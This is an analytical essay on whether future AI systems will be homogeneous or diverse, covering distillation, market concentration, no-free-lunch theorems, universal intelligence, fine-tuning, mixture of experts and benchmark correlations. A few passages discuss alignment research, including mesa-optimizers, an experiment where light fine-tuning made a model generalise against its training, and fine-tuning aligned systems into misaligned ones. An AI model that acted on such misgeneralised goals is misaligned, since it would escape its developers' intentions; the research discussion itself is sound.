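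A follower can get around this secrecy by training on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. It sends the leader's model a large number of questions, records the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without needing the leader's weights or recipe. The follower's model also learns the leader's mistakes, so distillation can make models alike in their errors as well as their abilities. Epoch AI devoted an April 2026 newsletter, listed in its *Open-weight models*, to whether Chinese and open-model companies can keep up this way. Companies publish so little of their training data that it is hard to know how much of it came from rival models. If the share is large, counting separate training runs overstates how many are independent.

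Developers also build new models out of old ones, as Hubinger expected. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of models with public data and code, was built from the weights of Apertus 1.0. It kept the same architecture and was trained further to add images and other kinds of input. This is good evidence of continuity in design, but we can't tell from it whether goals carry over in the same way.

The record on latecomers is mixed. *Apertus 1.5* says that fully open models are becoming rarer because development has become more expensive and complicated, and that they trail open-weight models, whose makers publish only the weights. Open-weight models are much closer to the best closed models. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had been four months behind since January. Epoch AI puts the difference at 8 points on its index, about the distance from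 GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, the delay would be nearly eight months.

Even an eight-month lead is short for Hubinger's purpose. He argues that a latecomer's system is safe because stronger systems surround it, but a system with dangerous capabilities can do harm however far ahead the leader is. The lead helps only if people use those months to prepare defences. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable machines can fine-tune it without the developer's caution.

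Use is more concentrated than development, though the evidence comes mostly from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) on the service, found that two DeepSeek models handled over half of all open-model use in late 2024. By late 2025, no open model had more than 25%, and five to seven models shared most of the use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measured dollars instead of tokens and found the opposite trend, with concentration among model makers rising by 72%. Both can be true if cheap work has spread over many open models while expensive work has gone to a few companies.

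We can gauge that 72% with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that sums the squares of the market shares. With six equal makers, the index is 1/6. If it rises 72%, it reaches about 0.29, the same as with three and a half equal makers.

Many applications use only one model. On OpenRouter, only 35.8% of applications used two or more in the latest month of the data. OpenRouter exists to make switching between models easy, so applications elsewhere may well be even less likely to use more than one.

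The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes a world with one dominant AI from an oligopoly of a few AIs and a "fully diluted" world of countless different AIs. The market of 2026 looks most like the oligopoly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects something similar for much more powerful systems. He told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that if one to five companies each run one to three of their smartest AIs, with a million copies of each, there are "basically 10 minds" making almost every decision. He counts all copies of a model as one mind, which leaves out any indexical preferences, meaning preferences each copy has about itself in particular.

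## Whether theory rules out one best system

Cost and copying could put one AI system in every office even if it were not the best at any particular job. Some defenders of diversity argue that mathematics rules out a best system. They cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that all learning or search methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. Hoel borrowed the name for a looser principle about adaptation. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems themselves to reject any definition of general AI that covers every task a computer could in principle do, because they say no system could meet it.

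### The theorems and their assumption

Wolpert (1996) proved the theorem about learning in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. A learner receives some inputs with their correct labels (the training set) and must predict the labels of other inputs. Only the new inputs count towards its score, because it could memorise the training labels. If the labels contain no random errors and every possible way of labelling the inputs counts equally, all learners make the same share of mistakes on average. With yes/no labels, that share is one half.

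This means that some absurd methods do as well on average as sensible ones. Developers usually choose among several learners by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, train each learner on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst, yet it does just as well when averaged over all labellings.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem about search. Suppose you want the lowest-scoring of a finite number of options, and can learn an option's score only by trying it. A search method uses the scores found so far to choose what to try next. Averaged over all possible assignments of scores to options, every method has the same chance of meeting any given sequence of scores. A method that moves towards lower scores therefore finds a low score no sooner,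 on average, than one that moves towards higher scores. The theorem compares methods only by how many different options they try, so two methods that tie could still need very different amounts of computing time.

### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose three inputs are each labelled yes or no. A learner sees the first two labels and must predict the third. Whatever it sees, exactly two of the eight possible labellings fit. If it sees "yes, yes", for example, the full labelling is either yes-yes-yes or yes-yes-no. Any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other, so if all eight labellings count equally, every prediction rule is right half the time.

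Now suppose that constant labellings, in which all three labels match, are more common. Each of the two constant labellings has a weight of 1/4, and each of the other six has a weight of 1/12. The rule to test is "if the two labels agree, repeat them; otherwise guess".

| Labels of inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Equal weights | Uneven weights | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes-yes-yes, no-no-no | 1/8 each | 1/4 each | always |
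| yes-yes-no, no-no-yes | 1/8 each | 1/12 each | never |
| the four in which labels 1 and 2 disagree | 1/8 each | 1/12 each | half the time |

With the uneven weights, the rule is right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + ½ × 4/12 = 2/3. The opposite rule, which predicts a change whenever the first two labels agree, is right with probability 1/3.

But uneven weights don't always favour the sensible rule. If yes-yes-no and no-no-yes each have weight 1/4 instead, the two rules swap scores. Wolpert and Macready make the general point that the world having some structure doesn't justify any particular method, because we must know what the structure is and build it into the method. Some uneven weightings even leave all search methods tied. If each of a hundred boxes holds a prize with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the order in which we open them makes no difference.

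Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the theorems were never an argument that all problems are equally common. The even average is a tool for studying a more general fact, that a method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it meets:

expected performance = sum over all problems of (probability of the problem × performance on it).

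These probabilities describe what the argument for diversity calls an environment, so the mathematics supports the premise that the best design depends on the environment. But it doesn't favor specialists, since a specialist does no better than random guessing when all problems count equally. It also doesn't establish how much real environments differ. A good method must do poorly on some problems, but those might all be problems that nobody ever meets.

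Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that all search methods tie on a set of equally likely problems if, and only if, shuffling the costs of any problem in the set always produces a problem that is also in the set. They argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. On a map of heights, for instance, neighbouring squares usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern. Sets that meet the condition are also very rare. With three options and two possible costs, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of problems qualify. With five options and two possible costs, only 63 of more than four billion do.

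### Scoring an agent over every environment

If problems should not count equally, we need some other way to weight them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and by "environment" they mean a single task or world, such as the game of chess. At each step, an agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. Its universal intelligence is

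Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ), which is at most 1, is the total reward agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 20 more bits than another counts about a millionth as much.

Legg and Hutter can't weight environments evenly because there are infinitely many of them. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating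 intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Generalists do well on this measure. IBM's Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else, and chess gets little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward after each observation. This learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random.

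AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because the weights are uneven, one agent can be best overall without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorems.

The system that is best overall can still do worse than others in some environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be answering yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The intelligent player still scores higher overall, because games with such a trap take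 longer to describe than games without one and so count for less in the total score.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is hard to turn into a practical test for much the same reason. The measure's weights also have little to do with what customers need, so a chess club choosing between Deep Blue and the crude learner should still take Deep Blue.

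### The language that measures simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Changing the language changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is the same for every environment. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the language could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines as long as the languages were simple. Hutter and Jan Leike later showed that in general the effect can be enormous.

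Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct languages in which certain strange environments have very short programs. For any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "always do nothing", there is an environment that seems ordinary until the agent breaks the rule, and then never gives reward again. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. In a suitable language, AIXI starts out almost certain that it is in this environment. As long as AIXI obeys the rule, it gets no evidence against this belief, because the environment looks just like an ordinary one.

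Suppose AIXI assigns hell a probability of 99%. Breaking the rule then has an expected reward of at most 0.01, since the reward can't exceed 1, and AIXI will obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. If the task is to predict a string of zeros and ones, and the rule gets every third symbol right, AIXI will keep getting a third of them right, even though coin flips would get half.

Whatever language we use to score agents, some version of AIXI built with another language scores close to the minimum. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum if we choose the right scoring language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a language that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing power, from taking any action.

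Leike and Hutter also show that every agent is on the frontier of the tradeoff if all computable environments count, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. That frontier includes even an agent that does nothing, so it is no use to a developer. Arguments about tradeoffs therefore need to start from a limited set of environments.

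Nobody has found a satisfactory test of which languages are natural, although Leike and Hutter call the rigged ones unnatural. One possible test would require a short translator between the chosen language and an ordinary one. But a rigged language could pass, because it may need only ten extra bits to run any ordinary program. The test also assumes that we already know which language is ordinary.

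More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploration can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter describe one agent that eventually overcomes a bad language, but only by taking actions it expects to turn out extremely badly.

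Goldfeder and colleagues have a different objection to universal intelligence, which is that no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But a system can score highly without being strong in all of them. In the version of the measure that Leike and Hutter study, later rewards count for less and less, so a large enough finite table of AIXI's early moves can score as close to AIXI as we like. The objection is still reasonable in practice, because if ten different observations are possible at each step, a table covering 20 steps needs about 10²⁰ entries.

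### Whether real problems have a common structure

Mathematics doesn't determine the weighting, but one might have an empirical basis if the problems people actually have are alike in some respect. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems tend to be simple, meaning that short programs can describe them, and that neural networks are biased towards simple answers.

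Most possible data can barely be compressed. Fewer than two in a million strings of zeros and ones of any given length have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. An even average over all problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which no learner can learn anything. To check whether real data are different, Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on various tables and photographs, then used the networks to compress the labels. Most sets of labels took up much less space than a plain list would, which is practically impossible for random labels.

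They then gave an image network data it was not designed for. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks into an image with one pixel per number. The network's design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, as they usually are in photographs, but the pixels in these images were arranged arbitrarily. The network still did well, and a preference for simple rules was enough to explain nearly all of its success.

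Language models showed the same bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas and found that the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula became more complex. The bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 models produced repetitive strings far more often than expected by chance.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in deciding how to build models. Wolpert had already objected that earlier arguments from simplicity merely assume one weighting of problems, which the theorems allow. He is right, but his objection does little to weaken their conclusion, because they offer evidence that real data have roughly this weighting.

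They also show that one learner can replace two designs with opposite strengths. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does better than a large vision transformer on small collections of pictures and worse on a big one. They combined the two networks' outputs and penalized reliance on the transformer unless the data warranted it. The combination performed well on both the small and large collections, but it required an extra network.

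This is good evidence that systems can share a learning method, but weaker evidence that they will have the same abilities, since one method can produce both a chatbot and a protein predictor. The argument also requires only that the image network do well on tables, so a network made for tables could still do better. The transformer, though popular, fails at some problems that have short solutions, because it does a limited amount of computing for each input. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but only up to the length of text the model can handle.

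### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two prominent researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible sequences of moves.

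Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared brains and AI base models to Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

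Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answered in their 2026 paper that they were not confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment, while Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task with enough time and resources. Goldfeder and colleagues think humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

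Limits on time matter. A program that tried every possible solution in turn would eventually solve any problem whose solution it could recognise, but it might take longer than the age of the universe. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that, for this reason, success in the very long run may need little intelligence. Hassabis's definition is too easy to satisfy because it includes learners that would be useless in practice.

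The point about a tiny fraction is less persuasive because it counts all problems equally, as the no-free-lunch theorems do. A form with 50 tick-boxes can be filled in 2⁵⁰ ways, so listing the answers that a single rule for accepting or rejecting it gives takes 2⁵⁰ bits, or about 140 terabytes. A system with less memory than that can't represent most of the possible rules. But nearly all the rules it misses are useless noise that no program much shorter than the list could describe.

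The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither believes a finite system can be best at everything, and Hassabis accepts that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, doesn't play perfectly. They disagree partly about whether "general" should describe what a system could learn in principle or what it can do with limited resources.

Hassabis disagrees with Goldfeder and colleagues about how much performance a finite system loses by being broad. Hassabis has described the goal as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task people can. Goldfeder and colleagues expect more specialized rivals to outperform such a system. Who is right depends on how large the loss is on the tasks people want done, and no theorem gives its size.

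## Whether one general system can specialise as needed

A developer can train a general system once and adapt it to each job, so it may not have to choose between one general system and many specialised ones. The drawbacks of using a general system then depend on how well the adaptation works. Several readers of Hubinger's forecast held a similar view, though they disagreed with him about how much the adapted systems would still have in common.

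### Shared methods, different trained models

One commenter on Hubinger's 2020 post, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, predicted that AI systems would have similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data. Another expected "homogeneous learning algorithms, heterogeneous trained models" because somebody will pay for a second training run after seeing the first succeed, whatever it costs. This commenter was unsure about the effect of fine-tuning, but thought it probably turns a model into more or less a different one.

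DeepMind used one learning method, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But it trained a separate network for each game, and the three networks had no abilities in common.

The first commenter also argued that AI systems should vary more than people do, because humans have very similar brains and grow up in fairly similar surroundings, whereas AlphaFold and GPT-3 learned from completely different material. That seems right for AI as a whole, but not for rival chat assistants, whose makers collect much the same web pages and sell to much the same customers.

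Goldfeder and colleagues think that sharing a learning method is a mistake. Shared tools and benchmarks (standard tests) favour the dominant design, so researchers explore fewer alternatives. They also think the dominant design has a basic flaw. Language models produce text one piece at a time, and if each piece has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that n pieces are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 100, that is 37%. But the formula assumes that errors are never fixed. If the system catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the effective e is 0.1% and the chance rises to 90%. So the flaw may be a reason to add checking without necessarily changing the design.

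### Whether fine-tuning only locates a task

Hubinger replied to the first commenter that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Once a system is general enough, he argued, fine-tuning only locates a task the system can already do, and every product made from it keeps the original system's aims. For example, if a model can already draft contracts, fine-tuning it on a few hundred sample contracts may only select which of its abilities it uses.

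The commenter asked whether this was true of GPT-3, which people were already fine-tuning for different tasks, and if not, what would be different about later systems. The commenter guessed that they would become *mesa-optimizers*, meaning trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. Hubinger said that "a relatively coherent mesa-optimizer" was about right, but he felt pretty uncertain. His reply therefore depends on a prediction about how advanced systems will work internally. If a model instead has a large collection of habits with no single goal behind them, fine-tuning could change some habits and leave the rest.

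Another commenter asked whether anything stops people from fine-tuning an aligned system into a misaligned one. Hubinger's argument does not rule this out. Enough further training can move the weights far from their starting values, so "locating a task" describes light fine-tuning better than heavy.

Even light fine-tuning can have surprising effects. Researchers fine-tuned a language model on benevolent goals recognisable from the *Terminator* films. The model's background knowledge included the films, and it generalised in a way that contradicted its training. The researchers point out that developers will not usually know in advance which such extrapolations a model's background knowledge makes possible.

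This experiment suggests that fine-tuning can change a model's goals. However, the unexpected behaviour depended on what the model already knew, so two companies that fine-tune the same base model on similar data might end up with products that share a fault neither company intended.

### Drexler's economy of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes a different division of labour. He describes AI systems by the services they provide to people in performing tasks, rather than by the sort of mind they might have. One of those services is developing new services. If no existing system can do a job, the development service produces one that can. The whole collection can therefore be general, and eventually superintelligent, even if no single system in it is general.

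This works because learning a task can be separated from performing it. A company can train a translation system in one place and use it in another, and the system doesn't have to keep learning while it translates. Drexler also argues that pooling experience speeds up development and spreads its cost. If every self-driving car reports its near misses to one training centre, all the cars can benefit from each report.

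Drexler's services can have narrow jobs and still know a great deal. He uses translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe, and he notes that wide knowledge of the world can improve it. A system that translates chemistry papers, for instance, translates better if it knows some chemistry. A broad base model fine-tuned for translation fits this description, so the spread of base models refutes less of Drexler's picture than it might seem to.

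Drexler was less successful on how to build broad abilities, which he thinks is best done by combining well-focused competencies. Hubinger expected developers to train one system *end to end*, adjusting all its parts together, because parts trained separately must each learn the same things. For example, an accounts module and a logistics module would both have to learn arithmetic and how to read an invoice.

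Developers have mostly built general models, consistent with Hubinger's view. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Google's Gemini 3, describes a field dominated by models that at least try to do everything. It names two exceptions, both for programming: OpenAI's Codex series and Tab, a model from the code-editor company Cursor.

### Three ways to specialise from one base

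A company can *fine-tune* a model for many jobs without storing a whole new set of weights for each one. In one common method, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. The correction is the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. If every table in the model gets a correction of this size, a company can store the base model and a thousand specialised versions in about five times the space of the base model alone.

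*Instructions and tools can* connect a general model to a specialised system outside it. A chat model that is poor at predicting protein shapes can send a protein's sequence to AlphaFold and explain the result to a biologist. The biologist deals only with the general assistant, but AlphaFold predicts the shape. Whether this counts as one system or two depends on whether we treat AlphaFold as part of the assistant.

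*Routing* takes place inside the model. In a *mixture of experts*, some of the network's layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. For an input x, the router gives each expert a score, keeps the few experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into shares g that add up to 1. The layer's output is

output = sum over the chosen experts of g(x) × (that expert's output for x).

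Suppose a model has 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) that it uses for every input, plus 64 experts of 1 billion parameters each. If the router picks two experts for each input, the model uses 8 billion of its 70 billion parameters, or about 11%, each time. It may use a different pair of experts for the next input.

The word "expert" is a little misleading, because what an expert handles may not match any subject a person would name. The router and the experts are trained together, and nobody assigns one expert to law and another to chemistry. The router selects experts again for every token, so a single sentence can pass through many of them.

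Goldfeder and colleagues see routing as an admission that one set of shared parameters can't serve every task well, but the work they cite on a design called the Switch Transformer presents it as a simple and efficient way to reach a trillion parameters. A developer might want more parameters for the same amount of computation even if the tasks didn't interfere with one another, so the popularity of routing is weak evidence that they do.

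Routing reduces the extra cost of running a general system, which was 36% in the earlier worked example. A model with routing can store knowledge of many subjects and use little of it for any one answer. The machines must still hold all 70 billion parameters in memory, but a provider with many customers can spread the cost of that memory among them.

### When tasks get in each other's way

Training one system on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Goldfeder and colleagues say this happens because the tasks compete for the model's limited capacity or because they require opposite changes to the same weights.

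A model with a single weight w shows the second cause. Suppose it outputs w for every input, and the right output is 1 in task A and −1 in task B. Its squared errors are then (w − 1)² on A and (w + 1)² on B. A specialist trained only on A reaches w = 1 and has no error on that task. A model trained equally on both tasks reaches w = 0 and has a squared error of 1 on each.

The conflict disappears if the model has a second weight and receives a signal t, equal to 1 for task A and −1 for task B, so that its output is a + bt. With a = 0 and b = 1, it is exactly right on both tasks. The conflict arose because the model had too few weights and no way to tell the tasks apart. A large language model usually has plenty of weights and a prompt that makes the task clear.

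Fine-tuning can cause a related problem, *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task destroys an old ability. If the developer fine-tunes the one-weight model on task A alone, w moves from 0 to 1 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. The two-weight model can avoid this. If the right answer for A changes to 2, training on A raises a and b by one half each. The output for A becomes 2, and the output for B stays at 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Real networks probably fall between these two cases.

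Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old tasks into the new training data, or by storing the change as a separate correction that they can switch off. Many customers won't need this, since a hospital, for example, loses nothing if its diagnostic model gets worse at writing poetry. But forgetting makes products built from one base model less alike in their abilities, and heavy fine-tuning for very different jobs could make those differences quite large.

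Sharing can also help, because each task supplies evidence about the others. Suppose each of two tasks requires the system to estimate a number from n noisy examples, with a noise variance of 1, and the two true numbers differ by d. Separate specialists each have an expected squared error of 1/n. A system that averages all the examples together has twice the data but aims at the midpoint between the two numbers, so its error is

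d²/4 + 1/(2n).

Full sharing therefore wins when d² is less than 2/n. A third system could estimate each number mainly from its own examples but give the other task's average a weight of 1/(nd² + 2), which is the best possible weight. Its error is

(1/n) × (1 − 1/(nd² + 2)).

Here are the results for d = 0.3.

| Examples per task | Separate specialists | Full sharing | Partial sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
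| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0725 | 0.0655 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0230 | 0.00099 |

With ten examples, even crude sharing beats the specialists, but with a thousand it does far worse than they do, and partial sharing gains only about 1%. Partial sharing never does worse than the specialists, though, so in this model breadth hurts performance only when the system shares in the wrong way. Real developers have a harder problem because they don't know d and a real system can run out of capacity.

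If this carries over to large models, specialists should do best in fields that have a lot of their own data and little in common with other fields. Protein structure looks like such a field. Medicine is less clear, because a medical adviser must also understand arithmetic and ordinary language, including phrases like "a funny turn", and a base model can learn these from non-medical data.

### AlphaFold as evidence for specialists

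Goldfeder and colleagues give AlphaFold as their main example of a successful specialist. Its makers chose its design, training and data for one scientific task, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would not match AlphaFold on proteins. For medicine and scientific discovery, they recommend building the strongest possible specialists and combining them where necessary.

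AlphaFold shows that concentrating on one task can work extremely well. It doesn't show how much a system loses by being general, because the earlier methods it beat were also made for proteins. A direct test would compare three systems with equal budgets: one trained only on proteins, one trained on proteins and everything else, and a general base model fine-tuned on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues' paper is an argument about the direction of research and reports no experiment of this kind.

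Supporters of specialised systems accept that a general system with specialised parts might match a specialist, so they disagree with supporters of general systems largely about whether customers will buy the specialists separately or inside one product. Separate products can have different makers and different faults, while everyone who buys the combined product depends on one company's choices.

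### One factor behind many test scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. If models had to give up a lot of skill in one area to gain it in another, those that did well on one benchmark would often do badly on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

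Epoch AI also looked for patterns across the whole set of scores with *principal component analysis*. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that captures most of what is left, and so on. If k benchmarks count equally and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component captures a share

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

of the total variance. With 20 unrelated benchmarks it would capture 5%, and with r at 0.5 it would capture 52.5%.

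In Epoch's data, the first component, which Epoch calls "General Capability", captures about half the variance. All of its weights are positive, and the largest are quite similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant against random data. It gives positive weights to The Agent Company, OSWorld and other tests of carrying out tasks on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

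The second component would have both positive and negative weights even if there were no tradeoff between computer tasks and mathematics, because the method requires it to be at right angles to the first component, which has only positive weights. The second component does suggest that developers' priorities affect how their systems perform, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar work.

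Epoch offers two explanations for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs success at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for that work. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds.

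In a deep world, a developer has little reason to build a specialist, because the same effort would improve a general model just as much. In a contingent world, today's models have similar profiles because their developers are seeking similar customers, and a developer with unusual customers could build something quite different. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. It sees stronger evidence in developers' spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, though that training may also help with other tasks.

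Half the variance is also less impressive than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations come out too high when the models span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose scores on two skills are uncorrelated among models of the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points each within each year, but the average score on both rises from 20 to 40 to 60 over three years. With equal numbers of models from each year, the correlation across all the models is 0.91. To find out whether this year's models are alike, researchers should compare only models from this year.

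Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, includes time in an analysis of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. He points out that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has. So a set of narrow systems could have a strong general factor if some were better than others at all of their few tasks, and a very broad system could belong to a population with no general factor.

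The number of factors found also depends on the tests and the method. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilić from the same year, which found a single general factor. It argues that a trustworthy answer needs tests covering nearly all the relevant abilities, and that psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for humans. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores with averages from similar models, which could hide a model's unusual strengths.

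*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 reanalysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single scale with four. In its model, the expected score on a benchmark rises with a weighted sum of four abilities, and each benchmark has its own weights, difficulty and allowance for lucky guesses. The lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

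The four-part version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. However, some of the improvement probably comes from differences between humans and AI rather than among AI systems, because the lab included groups of humans among the test-takers. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. Also, only 6% of the possible scores were filled in. Unless the lab added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of four abilities.

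### Two leading models on two tests

A difference in scores can easily look like specialisation, as a comparison from September 2026 shows. OpenAI published a table of results with *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new flagship model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in this table Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, with both models using tools. The two were almost equal on a combined index of programming work, at 67.2 and 67.0.

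The order reversed on a test of unsolved mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. To solve one, a system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two problems and Fable 5.1 solved none.

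Two problems are almost no evidence that Fable knows more and Astra is better at original mathematics. If the models were equally good, and each solution was equally likely to come from either, Astra would produce both a quarter of the time. Each system also had only one attempt per problem, so a second run might have gone differently.

The gap of nearly eight points on the exam is less likely to be luck, but "with tools" means the score measures a model together with its search engine and other software. Astra's score on a different benchmark rose from 63% to 99% when the testers changed the software connecting it to the test, and noze rightly treats such figures as measuring the complete system.

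Better evidence of specialisation would be one model leading another across many tests of one kind and trailing it across many tests of another, with the same tools and budget. Even then, both would be generalists, since either can write a contract or debug a program, which AlphaFold can't do.

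## Whether separately built models represent the world alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that capable models mostly work in similar ways inside, which similar test scores alone would not guarantee, and that they become more alike as they improve. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even photographs and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" are like two shadows of one ball, and a good enough learner should arrive at much the same representation from either.

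If the hypothesis is right, AI systems' internal representations will become alike whether or not anyone plans it. The systems could still have different goals, like the two assistants bidding for the same house.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

The first reason is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that must do many tasks have fewer ways to differ. A network that only has to tell day from night can use average brightness, the colour of the sky or the presence of street lamps. Most of these shortcuts are no longer enough if it must also recognise faces, read signs and judge distances. Predicting the next word amounts to a great many tasks, because people write about nearly everything.

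Size also matters because, if one representation is best, large networks are more likely to find it, while small ones may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations. The remaining argument is that networks are biased towards simple solutions, which leads them to the same few of the many that fit the data. Huh and colleagues think this bias gets stronger with size.

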